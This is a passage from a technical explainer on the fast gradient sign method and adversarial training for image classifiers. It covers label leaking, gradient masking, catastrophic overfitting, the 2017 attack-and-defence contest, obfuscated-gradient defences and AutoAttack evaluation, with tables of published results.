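The result resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but adversarial training puts the penalty inside the exponential, where its effect shrinks once the classifier is right by a wide margin. The four-pixel classifier used earlier has ‖w‖₁ = 8. With ε = 0.1, the attack raises the loss from 0.437 to 0.798 for an image of class 1 with a score of 0.6, but only from 0.0025 to 0.0055 for one with a score of 6. Weight decay with λ = 0.1 would add 0.8 in both cases.

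Weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do even more when there are several classes, because it penalises every class's weights as if the attacker could exploit all of them at once, which a single perturbation usually can't do. When Goodfellow and his co-authors applied L1 weight decay to the first layer of a maxout network, a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the ε that worked well in adversarial training, left the error on the training images above 5%. Smaller coefficients did no harm but didn't improve accuracy on new digits.

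### Resisting one step but not ten

Kurakin and colleagues scaled the method up to ImageNet, training Inception v3 on batches of 32 images and replacing 16 in each batch with attacked versions. An attacked image counted 0.3 times as much as a clean one, so attacked images carried about 23% of the total weight. Networks trained at a single ε resisted only that ε, so they drew a new value between 0 and 16 grey levels for each image. The attack was the one-step least-likely method. These are the top-1 accuracies at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale:

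| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One-step least-likely | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| BIM, 10 steps | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Iterative least-likely, 10 steps | 1.8% | 3.0% |

Training on one-step examples made the network almost fully robust to the one-step attack and lowered its clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Iterative attacks within the same budget still succeeded almost as often as before, because there were still misclassified images around each photograph that a single step no longer found.

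Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this produced no robustness and significantly reduced accuracy on clean images. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

### Reading the label off the perturbation

When Kurakin and colleagues used ordinary FGSM for both training and testing, the network did better on attacked images than on clean ones, with top-1 accuracy of 88.7% at ε = 8 and 76.6% on clean images. They traced the improvement to what they call label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and the perturbation is regular enough for a network to learn to recognise it and infer the label.

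The linear formula shows how this could happen. With two classes, FGSM adds −ε · sign(w) to every image of class 1 and +ε · sign(w) to every image of class −1. A detector for that pattern could identify the class without using the original image. The pattern is faint in any single pixel, but summing over thousands of pixels makes it easy to detect, just as it makes the attack effective. In a deep network the pattern varies from image to image, but evidently not so much that the label can't be recovered from it.

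Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image attacked without it. They retested the adversarially trained MNIST network of 2014 and found that it leaked at most 79 of 10,000 labels, at ε = 0.3. The attack caused many more errors than that, which explains why nobody had noticed the leaks.

Keeping the true label out of the attack prevents this false robustness, so Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the predicted label for testing and a one-step attack towards the least-likely class or a random one for training. Inception v3 trained and tested with the least-likely version had an accuracy of 73.4% at ε = 8, compared with 77.3% on clean images, so it no longer did better on adversarial images than on clean ones. The predicted label works badly for training. After 90,000 training steps,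 it gave an accuracy of 40.9% under FGSM at ε = 8, barely above the 37.9% for a network with no adversarial training, while the least-likely target gave 76.2%.

But label leaking can't explain the failure against iterative attacks. The network in the table above was never trained on perturbations computed from the true label, and a ten-step attack still defeated it.

### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that a network can achieve a low loss on one-step examples in two ways. It can become robust, so that no permitted change raises the loss much. It can also develop a form of gradient masking, in which the loss bends sharply near each image, so the gradient there points in a poor direction and the one-step attack produces harmless images. Both outcomes give a low training loss because one-step training measures the loss only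 at the clean image and at the end of the step.

An invented example with one pixel shows the effect. Let u be the change to the pixel in grey levels and s the correct class's lead over the highest wrong class:

- s = −u when u is below −0.5
- s = 1 + u when u is between −0.5 and 0.5
- s = 2 − u when u is above 0.5

Brightening the pixel by 5 gives s = −3, an error. But the slope is reversed at the clean image, so FGSM darkens the pixel by 5 and raises the lead to 5. Two gradient steps of 2.5 also fail, because the first darkens the pixel and the second returns it to its original value. Moving the pixel by 1 in a random direction and then taking a gradient step of 4 succeeds whether the random move brightens or darkens the pixel, because that move leaves the small region where the slope is reversed.

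Tramèr and colleagues looked for this kind of bend in Kurakin and colleagues' network. On 1,000 images, the one-step attack on an ordinary Inception v3 reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. (They write "within 19%" of the optimum, but the fall to 7% is a deterioration only if the figures are the share reached.) The average cosine between the one-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average norm was larger for the adversarially trained network, at 0.17 compared with 0.10, so the loss wasn't flat near the images.

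They then attacked both networks in four ways with a budget of about 16 grey levels. The table gives top-1 error rates on 10,000 images. Both networks misclassified 22.0% of clean images.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | After one-step training |
|---|---|---|
| One-step least-likely | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| The same, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
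| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

An attacker who has the ordinary network's weights does much better against it than one working from another model. The reverse is true for the network trained on one-step examples, as it was to a lesser degree for the 2014 MNIST network. One-step images made on the trained network were also weaker against other models. They fooled Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for images made on the ordinary network. This weaker transfer is evidence against the idea that the trained network had merely learned to recognise the attack it was trained on.

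The attack in the third row, in its untargeted form, is

x′ = x + α · sign(z)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓJ(x′, y))

where z is Gaussian noise and α is half of ε. It needs only one gradient, yet against the trained network it was stronger than two gradient steps. The first gradient was evidently less useful than a random direction, as in the one-pixel example. The random step also helped against the ordinary network, though much less.

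Training on this attack did not solve the problem. An MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way had above 90% accuracy against the same attack, but only 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD.

### Borrowing attacks from other networks

Training on one-step examples can weaken the attack that generates them, because the perturbations depend on the weights being trained. Ensemble adversarial training computes some of the perturbations on other networks, whose weights stay fixed, so training cannot change those perturbations. For each batch, Tramèr and colleagues used either the network in training or one of two or three networks trained beforehand.

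They tested the results with attacks transferred from networks that had played no part in the training, and recorded the most damaging attack in each case. These are top-1 error rates at the same budget:

| Network and training | Clean | White-box, one-step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
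| Inception v3, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training gives better protection against every attacker who has to work from another model, although it scores worse on the white-box one-step test. It also made the gradients more informative. With three fixed networks, the one-step attack again reached 18% of the loss found by the iterative attack, close to the figure for an ordinary network.

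The protection works only against transferred attacks. When the attacker had the model's weights, the iterative and random-step attacks caused about as many errors as they did after one-step training. The Inception-ResNet model came first among 70 submissions in the opening round of the 2017 contest on attacks and defences, where the attackers did not have its weights. The scores were averages over many attacks, which can hide a serious weakness. The defence that won the final round averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks.

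### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues instead made the attack used in training stronger. They wrote the goal as two nested optimisation problems:

minimise over θ the average of max J(x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the worst permitted change to each image, and in the outer problem, the defender chooses weights θ that keep the loss small even under that change. If the true worst-case loss were near zero for an image, no permitted perturbation could change its predicted label. FGSM training fits the same formula, but replaces the inner maximum with the loss at the perturbation that maximizes a linear approximation.

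Danskin's theorem justifies training by finding the worst perturbation δ, then holding it fixed while making an ordinary update to the weights. If the loss is smooth, its gradient with respect to the weights, computed at the worst δ, gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these networks, because their loss isn't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In practice, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily. But when gradient masking leaves FGSM's perturbation far from the maximum, this argument gives no reason to expect progress.

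Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with large perturbation budgets performed poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. They attribute this to label leaking. At small budgets, the loss is often close to linear, so FGSM finds nearly the same images as PGD and is a reasonable substitute in training.

PGD training gave much better results. With ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, an MNIST network classified 89.3% of test digits correctly under 100 steps of PGD from 20 starting points. A wide CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven steps at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, was 87.3% accurate on clean images and 45.8% accurate under 20 steps of PGD. Its accuracy under FGSM was 56.1%, so a one-step test would overstate even this network's robustness by about ten percentage points.

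Testing only with FGSM can greatly overstate a classifier's robustness. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier could really be that accurate at ε = 0.7.

The networks also had to be larger than ordinary classification requires. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from clean images. This is consistent with Kurakin and colleagues' suspicion about their failure on ImageNet. Training was also slow, because seven attack steps add seven forward and backward passes to each weight update.

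### One step with a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that one-step training could produce real robustness after all. They noticed that the "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues resisted PGD although it resembled FGSM training. One difference was that it started each attack from the previous batch's perturbation instead of from zero. Any start away from zero might therefore be enough, so they used a random one:

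1. Draw each entry of δ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at x + δ and add α times its sign to δ.
3. Clip δ to the budget.
4. Update the weights using the loss at x + δ.

Tramèr and colleagues had also used a random step, but its size was fixed, and with α = ε/2 it changed every pixel value by either 0 or ±ε. In Wong and colleagues' method, the final change can take any value within the budget. They tested their CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 with 50 steps of PGD from 10 random starting points.

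| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

A shorter run of 15 passes through the data reached 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes on one graphics card. The original PGD training code took almost 83 hours on the same hardware. Much of the speed-up comes from a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which also make PGD training faster. Wong and colleagues describe their method as just as effective as PGD training, which is true when compared with the result Mądry and colleagues published. With the same speed-ups, however, PGD training reached robust accuracy 4.6 percentage points higher,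 though it took more than five times as long.

Wong and colleagues addressed the possibility of gradient masking, raised by the earlier failures, with a formal verification method. It calculates exactly whether any permitted change can alter a label, which is feasible for small MNIST networks. At ε = 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, they proved that 96.8% of test digits were safe for the network trained with one step, and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD. These results don't depend on the quality of any attack, whereas for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the evidence is still only that strong attacks failed.

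### Robustness that vanishes within an epoch

The zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. Stopping before the drop preserves some robustness. For FGSM started from a zero perturbation, early stopping gave 38.9% accuracy under PGD, but only 71.1% on clean images.

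*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes one such collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Around the 23rd epoch (pass through the training data), the model's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have mistaken the collapse for an improvement.

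To measure how far the gradient can be trusted, they define gradient alignment as the average of

cos(∇ₓJ(x, y), ∇ₓJ(x + η, y))

where η is a random point within the budget. The value is 1 if the gradient points the same way everywhere in the box, in which case FGSM finds the best perturbation. During the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. This is the same fault that Tramèr and colleagues found on ImageNet, seen as it develops.

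With a random start and the recommended step of 1.25ε, training worked up to ε = 9/255 instead of 6/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero. Wong and colleagues had suggested that the random start helps because the pixel changes then cover the whole range from −ε to ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every pixel change in PGD training to be exactly ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so covering the whole range can't be what matters.

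They argue instead that the random start makes the perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. For ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the root-mean-square change is about 7.1 grey levels, compared with 8 for plain FGSM. If so, plain FGSM with a step of 7 grey levels and no randomness should do equally well. With early stopping, its robust accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for the full step of 8.

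Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to

1 − cos(∇ₓJ(x, y), ∇ₓJ(x + η, y))

The penalty keeps the gradient consistent within the perturbation budget, so one step remains a good attack. Training with it did not collapse even at ε = 32/255 or after 200 epochs. However, training takes about three times as long as with FGSM because updating the weights requires differentiating a gradient.

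Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, where one filter became an edge detector that greatly amplifies small random noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about where it had been before the collapse. In deep networks, they couldn't find individual filters responsible for the overfitting. They also found that a random start doesn't always help. In their ImageNet test at ε = 6/255, the network trained with a random start lost its robustness after three epochs, while the one trained with plain FGSM did not, though they didn't repeat the experiment with other seeds.

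### Recent explanations and remedies

Researchers still disagree about what triggers the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes it to "abnormal" adversarial examples, training images whose loss goes down when the attack should have raised it. FGSM produces one in the one-pixel example above. A few such images appear before the collapse, and the paper proposes a penalty to discourage them.

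Other remedies change the attack. *SORA* (2026) groups existing methods mainly into those that add randomness, those that add a penalty and those that adapt the step size. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) uses norms of the gradient to adapt the norm that defines the step, instead of adding random noise. The method takes 1.02 times as long as FGSM training. However, its best reported result on CIFAR-10, 49.6% under the AutoAttack test suite, uses a noisy start and an extra consistency term.

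Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studies the weights instead of the attack. Pan repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights every 100 batches, together with a running average of them. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights' accuracy under PGD stayed at 44–46% throughout. When Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69–77%. On this account, the weights drift away from the robust solution because the training loss is almost the same at both points, so training does not correct the drift.

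The measurements fit Tramèr and colleagues' point that one-step training has two kinds of solution, but "drift" may understate the role of the training loss. Pan's training used label smoothing of 0.4, which, as usually defined, keeps the loss above about 1.44 even for a perfect classifier. Assigning equal probability to each of ten classes gives a loss of 2.30. A change of 7.5% in a loss of 1.9 is therefore about a sixth of the range between those two values. The jump in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded also suggests that the collapsed network does better at its training task. Pan accepts that the drift under plain FGSM training has a persistent direction, which eventually moves the average too.

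Pan's remedy checks PGD accuracy on 1,000 validation images after every epoch. If it is more than 8 percentage points below its best value so far, the weights go back to their running average. This cannot rescue plain FGSM training, so Pan combined it with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the logits for the clean and attacked versions of an image. These are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, from a benchmark that Pan co-wrote:

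| Training method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% |
| LIET (2025) | 50.0% |
| Pan's method | 50.5% |
| PGD | 44.3% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% |

FGSM training scores above zero in this benchmark because the benchmark keeps the weights from the epoch with the best PGD accuracy. LIET, which Pan also co-wrote, tries to remove label information from training, so the concern behind label leaking is still current. The best one-step methods now match PGD training when weights are averaged and clearly beat it when they are not. Pan's method takes 1.05 hours per run and PGD takes about two, a much smaller time saving than Wong and colleagues reported.

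The improvement over LIET is half a percentage point, and the evidence that the reset prevents collapse is weak. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, compared with none of four with it. As Pan notes, four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The result also depends on the threshold. With the same seed, a limit of 8 points gave a final accuracy of 50.6% and a limit of 10 gave 7.9%, because the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated. In one other run without a reset, PGD accuracy stayed high on the validation images while robustness on the test images disappeared, so the check would not have detected the collapse.

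## How the method became the standard baseline and why it is no longer a sufficient test

FGSM became a common first attack to run on a new classifier, even though a network can learn to resist it without becoming robust. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) calls it the most widely used method of adversarial evaluation in the literature, although Croce and Hein described PGD in 2020 as the most popular test of robustness. Between 2017 and 2020, a good score against FGSM became much weaker evidence of robustness.

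### Why researchers adopted it

FGSM needs one gradient per image, so attacking a whole test set takes only a few times as long as classifying it. It also leaves little to tune, because its only setting is ε. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* lists five settings for Carlini and Wagner's attack: the confidence margin, the learning rate, the starting value of c, the number of binary-search steps and the number of iterations per step. Poor choices can make such an attack fail and the model look robust. Croce and Hein count badly tuned attacks among the frequent mistakes in published evaluations.

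Because ε fixes the size of the change, an FGSM test gives a single accuracy. Readers can compare that accuracy with another paper's if both papers use the same images and pixel scale.

Shared software made such comparisons easier. The CleverHans library, which dates from 2016, had eleven attacks by version 2.1.0 in 2018. Its developers argued that results from different papers are comparable only if everyone uses the same attack code, since a high accuracy may mean either a robust model or a badly written attack. They changed the library's main version number whenever they fixed a bug that affected published results. *A Counter-Forensic Method for CNN-Based Camera Model Identification* (2018), which attacks networks that identify which camera took a photograph, used the library and repeated the argument about comparability.

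The CleverHans documentation also shows how people used FGSM. Its example sentence for reporting a benchmark gives a test accuracy of 97.9% on images "modified by fgsm with eps of 0.3" and mentions no other attack. Shared code prevents implementation errors, but a correctly implemented attack can still be weak. According to the documentation, however, high accuracy measured with CleverHans meant that a model was robust. In the same year, Goodfellow (2018) told his audience in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that benchmarking with the library would make them sure of robustness to the best known attacks.

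*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) lists CleverHans alongside AdversariaLib and ALFASVMLib, both from the University of Cagliari, and researchers could later use Foolbox as well. But many newcomers probably learned about FGSM from the official PyTorch and TensorFlow tutorials. The TensorFlow tutorial uses a photograph of a Labrador to attack a small network trained on ImageNet. It describes FGSM as one of the first and most popular attacks, but notes that researchers have since found more powerful ones and refers readers to CleverHans for those.

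### The 2017 contest

Google Brain organised a contest for NIPS 2017, a major machine-learning conference, because researchers who test their own defences may overlook the attack that breaks them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* explains that each attack was a program that altered 5,000 secret images without access to the defences. It had 500 seconds per 100 images and could change each pixel value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 grey levels. The organisers clipped any larger changes to the limit and ran the altered images through every defence. An untargeted attack's score was the share of these trials that ended in a wrong label.

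| Untargeted attack | Rank | Score | Score against the most resistant defence | Median time per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 1 | 78.2% | 13.6% | 423 s |
| Huang | 2 | 77.7% | 34.1% | 421 s |
| FGSM (organisers' baseline) | 44 | 34.6% | 1.7% | 17 s |

The track had 91 submissions, so roughly half did no better than a single gradient step. The leading entries did far better but used far more computation. Dong and colleagues took ten steps with momentum against eight networks at once, half of them adversarially trained, for 80 gradients per image. Sangxia Huang repeated the sign step against seven networks and randomly distorted the picture's perspective before computing each gradient. Both methods still moved pixels by the sign of a gradient. Huang found that the random distortions severely weakened targeted attacks, so he left them out of his targeted entry.

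Like the winning defence, a baseline network that Tramèr and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples made using other models had a weakness that wasn't visible in its average score. It averaged 77.3%, but one attack reduced it to 1.9%. The defence with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, ranked only 24th on average.

Two contests followed in 2018. One had nearly the same rules as the 2017 contest, whose entrants had to publish their code, so new teams could start from the winning attacks. Sharma and Le (2018) report in *CAAD 2018* that they won both of its attack tracks. The other, the NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge, let attackers query the defences and scored attacks by the L2 size of the change. According to *Guessing Smart* (2018), whose method came second in the targeted track, most winning attacks were variants of PGD transferred from groups of adversarially trained networks.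 The paper bases this on personal correspondence, since most teams had not yet published their methods.

### The L∞ budget and its critics

FGSM probably helped make the L∞ norm the default. Its sign step maximizes a linear approximation of the loss only under that norm, and BIM and PGD kept both the step and the norm. Of the 49 deterministic defended models that Croce and Hein tested in 2020, 43 were trained for L∞ robustness and only six for L2.

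Certain values of ε also became standard. Croce and Hein's tables use 0.3 on the 0–1 scale for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Mądry and colleagues chose the first two for PGD training. The 2014 FGSM paper had used 0.25 for MNIST. Some researchers round 8/255 to 0.031, so Croce and Hein list those researchers' models separately.

The standard budgets make results comparable, but they don't describe what an attacker would do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most papers on defences study "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Their central example is someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and has to get past a copyright detector. The viewers want the stream to get through, so they will accept a cropped picture, a wide border or a film of a television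 screen. The copy has to preserve the fight but needn't look identical to the original. Even a slight crop would usually exceed an L∞ budget of 8 grey levels.

Other attackers have no original image to stay close to. A person in disguise, for example, only has to look like somebody, because a guard who never saw the undisguised face can't compare the two. Gilmer and colleagues looked for cases in which the attacker must avoid suspicion, such as a television advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant. Even there, hiding the command matters only if someone is listening and the device doesn't confirm it aloud. They ask researchers who claim a security motive to describe at least one realistic attacker who would have to stay within the chosen limits.

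Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that norm limits are "highly limited" as a model of real threats, but defend them as well defined, which makes it possible to test and refute a claim of robustness. They also argue that a model which fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker. This argument is convincing for an attacker who can edit the image file and has more freedom than the norm allows, but weaker for one who can only alter an object in front of a camera and so can't set each pixel separately. Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, so this is partly a disagreement about emphasis.

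Carlini and colleagues also give reasons to test a system even when there is no attacker. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attack searches for one deliberately. Gilmer and colleagues explicitly exempt work done for such reasons from their criticism. The L∞ budget is therefore easier to justify as a test of worst-case behaviour than as a description of an attacker.

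### Defences that only hid the gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. They could not lower the accuracy claimed for the remaining two, which both used adversarial training.

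Stochastic activation pruning, one of the broken defences, was originally tested only against a single gradient step. It switches off units at random each time the network runs, so a gradient computed on one run is a poor guide to the next. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at ε = 0.015 on the 0–1 scale and to 0% at ε = 0.031.

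Another defence, thermometer encoding, was based on Goodfellow's linear explanation and was meant to make the network less linear. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding normally on the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth function of similar shape on the backward pass. The gradients this gives are slightly wrong, but following them over many steps still produces images that the network misclassifies.

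These are accuracies at ε = 0.031, as first reported and under the new attacks:

| Defence | Reported | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

PGD training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy, so adding thermometer encoding made the network easier to attack. PixelDefend uses a generative model to make each image more probable before classifying it.

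In the 2017 contest, Xie's team added random resizing to an adversarially trained network and came second among the defences, with an average score of 92.4%. The team wrote in 2018 that even attackers who know about the resizing can't completely break the defence in practice. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over random sizes and positions, and made an Inception v3 network with random resizing classify every test image as a wrong label they had chosen. They didn't attack the combination used in the contest, so their result doesn't measure how well that entry would resist the same method.

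They also listed five signs that an evaluation may be measuring a hidden gradient:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the weights succeeds more often than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

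The first sign makes FGSM useful even to researchers who don't trust its score. But an evaluation may show none of these signs and still be wrong. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) complain that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add random noise. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case.

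### What an FGSM result proves

When FGSM makes a model misclassify an image, this proves that the model isn't robust at that image for the perturbation budget used. If the model still gives the right label, the test has shown only that one permitted change is harmless. The box of permitted changes to a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3,072 corners, and FGSM normally tries one. Accuracy under FGSM is therefore just an upper limit on robust accuracy, which can be zero after catastrophic overfitting.

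Carlini and colleagues advise researchers never to use FGSM as the only attack. They point out that Goodfellow and his co-authors designed it to demonstrate linearity and never meant it as a strong test. They also warn against testing a model with the attack used to train it. Running BIM and PGD together adds little, because they are nearly the same attack. An evaluation should include attacks that work in different ways, and at least one designed against the particular defence.

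One check on an attack is that its success rate should never fall when its budget grows, because every change that was permitted before is still permitted. One-step attacks such as FGSM can fail this check even on undefended networks, because they always step to the edge of the budget and miss changes that would have worked inside it. The one-step least-likely attack failed it this way on ImageNet.

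Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 50 of a set of 100, and another fools it on images 41 to 90. Each attack alone leaves the model with 50% accuracy, but the model classifies only ten images correctly under both, so its robust accuracy is at most 10%.

### AutoAttack

Researchers who tried to follow this advice still made mistakes, according to Croce and Hein, because every new defence needed its own tuning. In 2020 they released AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

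- **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size.
- **Targeted APGD** uses a different loss and aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the label, again with nine targets.
- **Square Attack** tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and uses no gradient.

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε. At each checkpoint, if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. In a run of 100 steps, the first checkpoints come after steps 22, 41 and 57. The two APGD attacks together compute about 1,000 gradients per image, compared with one for FGSM.

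The new loss avoids the rounding errors that make gradients vanish when a network is very confident. For correct class y, with z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ the highest and third-highest logits, its untargeted form is

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

If the correct logit is 5 and the others are 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by ten does not change this loss, but it does change the cross-entropy.

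Under AutoAttack, 48 of the 49 non-random models had lower accuracy than published. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The table compares three familiar training methods with defences by Wang and Zhang (2019), Pang and colleagues (2020) and Taghanaki and colleagues (2019). The budget is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Dataset | Published | AutoAttack |
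|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| One-step training, random start | CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| "Free" adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| Wang and Zhang | CIFAR-10 | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Taghanaki and colleagues | MNIST | 64.3% | 0.0% |

The three adversarial training methods lost three to five points, so their original evaluations were roughly right. Wang and Zhang's network had appeared far more robust than any of them but turned out to be less robust.

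Even a strong attack can fail on a network that another attack breaks. Against the network of Pang and colleagues, 100 steps of APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.5%, while the targeted version reduced it to 0%. On another CIFAR-10 defence, FAB failed on every correctly classified image, but Square Attack, which uses no gradients, cut accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%. Square Attack was also the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks. Carlini and colleagues treat a gradient-free attack that beats white-box attacks as strong evidence of gradient masking, so even the best MNIST defences may mask their gradients a little.

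For one of those networks, at least 93.32% of the test digits are provably safe. AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified, so no attack could lower that figure by more than 0.64 points. Most networks have no such proof, and Croce and Hein present AutoAttack only as the minimum test for a new defence.

AutoAttack has since become a common standard. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had ranked more than 120 defences by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known from any attack, since other attacks may succeed where AutoAttack fails. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses AutoAttack to measure robustness, citing its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

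Croce and Hein's tests also show how much accuracy defended networks could keep under attack by 2020. The most robust CIFAR-10 network, which was trained with extra data, kept 59.5% accuracy at 8/255. The only ImageNet network tested under an L∞ budget kept 27.6% at 4/255.

### Where FGSM is still useful

FGSM is still useful as a quick check that a stronger attack is working. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reviews a defence called Sabre and lists among the warning signs that the original evaluation found higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. PGD should do at least as well as FGSM, so the most likely explanation was a fault in the evaluation. The evaluation also reported only 30% accuracy for PGD training at ε = 0.3, where the correct figure is above 90%. Correcting one line of code broke the defence.

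Researchers also still use single steps to reduce the computation that adversarial training requires, with the precautions against catastrophic overfitting described earlier. FGSM is still taught, too. The output shown in the TensorFlow tutorial comes from a run in December 2025.

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* still uses FGSM as its primary gradient-based test of robustness, although it combines the result with other measures and says that FGSM is "not the complete picture". It also trains its "hardened" models on FGSM images and reports that they resist FGSM better than undefended ones. Carlini and colleagues warned against this overlap between training and testing in 2019. A ten-step PGD attack on the same models would help to show whether they are robust or have only learned to resist a single-step attack.

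## The printed-photograph experiment

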